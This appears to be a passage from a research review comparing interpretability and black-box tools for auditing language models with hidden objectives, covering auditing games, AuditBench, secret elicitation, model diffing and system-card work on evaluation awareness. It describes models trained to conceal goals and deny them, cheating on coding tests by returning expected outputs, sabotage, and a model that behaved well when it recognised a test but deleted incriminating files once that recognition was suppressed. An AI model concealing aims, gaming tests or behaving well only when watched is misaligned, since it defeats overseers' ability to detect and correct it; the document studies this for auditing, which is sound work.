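The rate falls from 59% to 5% in a single step. The push may have switched off the objective at that point, or it may have become strong enough to disrupt the answers in general. Wu and Che's control score doesn't show which happened. It counts mentions of the planted objective in answers that contain none with or without the push, so an incoherent answer about gardening would also score zero.

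A better control would be a random direction of the same length, and the test should also measure whether the answers still make sense. Wu and Che also report no suppression test for the SAE or the crosscoder, so there is no evidence that directions from the residual dictionary control the behaviour better than directions from those two.

### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever reward models, the automated graders used in training, would score highly, and to conceal this objective.

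*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams identified it by inspecting active SAE features, though SAEs were one of several techniques they used. This test was more demanding than Wu and Che's because the auditors had to work out what to look for. But with four teams and several tools, it can't show how much the SAEs contributed.

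Human teams can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play repeatedly. In one transcript, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

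Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its agent winning the auditing game. This is among the most favourable results for looking inside a model, but the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, and outside auditors rarely have the training data.

A model that doesn't hide its aims is easier to detect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

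### SAEs compared with simpler tools

Later benchmarks compare tools on many models at once. In most of them, SAEs added little or did worse than prompting.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had one of the better results for SAEs. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hints at but never says, an encoded instruction that it follows, and the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. To choose which SAE features to show it, the researchers scored each feature by

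$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log \frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average strength on selected tokens of the prompt and $d_f$ is the share of all text on which it is active. A feature with average strength 2 that is active on 10% of text scores 4.6. One with average strength 1 that is active on 0.1% of text scores 6.9. The formula favours features that are unusual for the model, so it needs no control transcripts of the kind Wu and Che used.

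In most settings, guesses based on SAE features were better than guesses based on the model's answer alone. Features taken from the original model on the same text generally did not help, which is good evidence that the signal came from the planted secret. But a simpler method, *prefilling*, worked better than SAE features. It makes the model continue an answer someone else has begun, such as "My secret is:". Prefilling methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They were much less effective for the secret word, as were all the other tools on direct questions.

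#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. The behaviours include flattery, loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on programming tests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another language model to write many varied inputs and collect the responses. These tools raised the success rate to 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation and 51.6% with prefilling. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

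A group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An SAE helped the agent find this behaviour in one of them, raising its success from 1 of 16 runs with chat alone to 8 of 16. The agent saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. Prefilling with varied inputs still worked better, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

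In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The audited model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between surfacing evidence and solving the case the *tool-to-agent gap*. Wu and Che's ranks measure only whether a tool surfaces evidence.

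AuditBench used its SAE without a reference model. The agent received features that were active on 50 general prompts and had passed a coherence filter, but it was not told which ones were unusual for Llama. An atlas or crosscoder is meant to supply that information. None of the benchmarks in this section includes either tool, so their results are stronger evidence against SAEs used alone than against comparisons between models.

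#### When the model won't explain itself

Zhong and colleagues tested whether internal tools are most useful to an auditor when a model's own explanations are misleading. They used 720 small Gemma models, each of which decides yes or no according to a hidden rule, for example one based on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the risk of a request. A third of the models explain their rule correctly, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third confidently describe a different rule. An AI auditor gets ten example decisions and the output of one tool, then predicts further decisions.

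When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much a small change to each part of the prompt would change the decision. SAE features gave no reliable benefit, even when the researchers used gradients to choose the most relevant ones.

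Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that most internal tools mainly reflect what is in the prompt, such as the fact that logging is off, while gradients also reflect whether that fact affects the decision. Feature labels have a similar weakness because they describe the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does.

### How the planted behaviour was trained

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Narrow fine-tuning repeats the same content many times, which can leave traces in the activations even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues noticed this effect in an earlier draft, when they trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations and internal tools were unrealistically effective on it. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data.

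Szablewski and colleagues systematically tested the effect of the training method. They used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often. The success of internal tools still varied greatly with the method.

In a more realistic method, the researchers changed part of the original training data instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. The resulting models were often harder to interpret. Models trained on the answers of another model with the planted behaviour were also often harder to interpret, usually by a wide margin. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

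Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the effect of internal tools depended on how the model was trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Each of Wu and Che's models was made with a small LoRA for a single conspicuous topic, so the six successes are less varied than they seem. A behaviour spread throughout a model's training could be much harder to isolate in a residual dictionary.

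### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study behaviours that nobody planted. Their system searches a model's answers to real user prompts for something odd, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

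The researchers turned these experiments into a test in which an AI predictor receives the original conversation and a proposed edit, and must judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor can call an internal tool up to five times. The SAE tool lists the 15 strongest features, with labels, at up to 32 token positions per call.

Neither SAEs nor two other tools that describe activations in words improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs improved some answers, but they misled the predictor or missed the cause about as often.

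This is strong evidence against using a list of active features to explain a behaviour. It is weaker evidence against features in general, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and ablation, which would have let the predictor approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The predictor also received a specific hypothesis to judge, which an auditor often doesn't have.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. They say SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting or steering concepts that researchers have already chosen, but remain promising for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The AI regulation case in AuditBench fits this view, but the benchmark as a whole fits it less well, because the agent did not know the hidden behaviours and SAEs still rarely helped.

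### Comparing two models by what they write

Models can be compared by their answers alone, without using their activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and looked for systematic differences in two ways. In the first, a language model described the differences in each pair of answers, then grouped and summarised them. In the second, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processed all the answers, and the researchers listed the features whose frequency differed most between the two models' answers.

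The methods did about equally well at finding differences that also held on new prompts. The language model's descriptions were more abstract, while the SAE method picked out specific tokens and syntax. For two versions of Gemini, the language model's description of the newer one was "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method picked out pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one.

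Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the hidden assumption in a Gemma model trained to treat its user as a woman, because the assumption rarely affected the answers to those prompts. Cywiński and colleagues had trained such models and found that features from the model's own activations helped to reveal the user's gender. The tasks aren't equivalent, because their auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options. Still, activations could add something, because the SAE in Kempf and colleagues' study processes only finished text and can't detect anything that the models compute but don't express.

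### Feature tracking in system cards

AI developers publish *system cards*, reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* uses SAE features to track changes during post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers compared how strongly each feature was active on the same test prompts in an earlier snapshot of the model and in the final version.

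Some of the prompts were *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" became stronger on these prompts during training. This raised the concern that the model might be behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

To check this, the researchers steered the model away from these and similar directions. Without steering, the model misbehaved on none of 100 honeypot prompts. With steering, it misbehaved on 0–5% of them for most directions and as many as 8–9% for some. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misbehaviour. A control of this kind, which Wu and Che's suppression experiments lack, makes the causal claim more convincing. On other tests, the same steering had little or no effect on misbehaviour.

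Simpler methods found much of the same thing. In over 80% of its honeypot answers, the model said outright that it might be in a test. Anthropic also used *logit diff amplification*, which compares two models by their scores for the next token and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the old model gives two tokens equal scores of 1, and the new one gives them scores of 2 and 1. The first token's probability then rises from 50% to 73%. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified scores are 3 and 1, and the probability is 88%. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way made the model's mentions of being tested more frequent and earlier.

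The researchers also made steering directions without an SAE. They made one by subtracting the model's activation on "The following is a real scenario" from its activation on "The following is a fictional scenario". In longer automated audits, this direction and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content were the two that most clearly increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Once the researchers knew which concept to look for, the SAE had no clear advantage.

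The researchers made another direction from a pair of prompts, one of which said the model was being tested. Suppressing this direction hinted that the model can recognise a test without saying so. In one honeypot, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed the direction. When the model didn't mention a test, the SAE features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned, so they explain a small part of its behaviour.

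Anthropic has continued to look for such signs in later models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, says that Anthropic automatically monitored transcripts sampled during post-training for features for reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, says that the SAE comes from a single snapshot and that the researchers use gradients to find features that affect the output.

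A developer can compare snapshots this way because they all descend from the same model and can share one SAE. The comparison can show that a feature grew stronger during training, but not whether it is unusually strong compared with the same feature in other companies' models.
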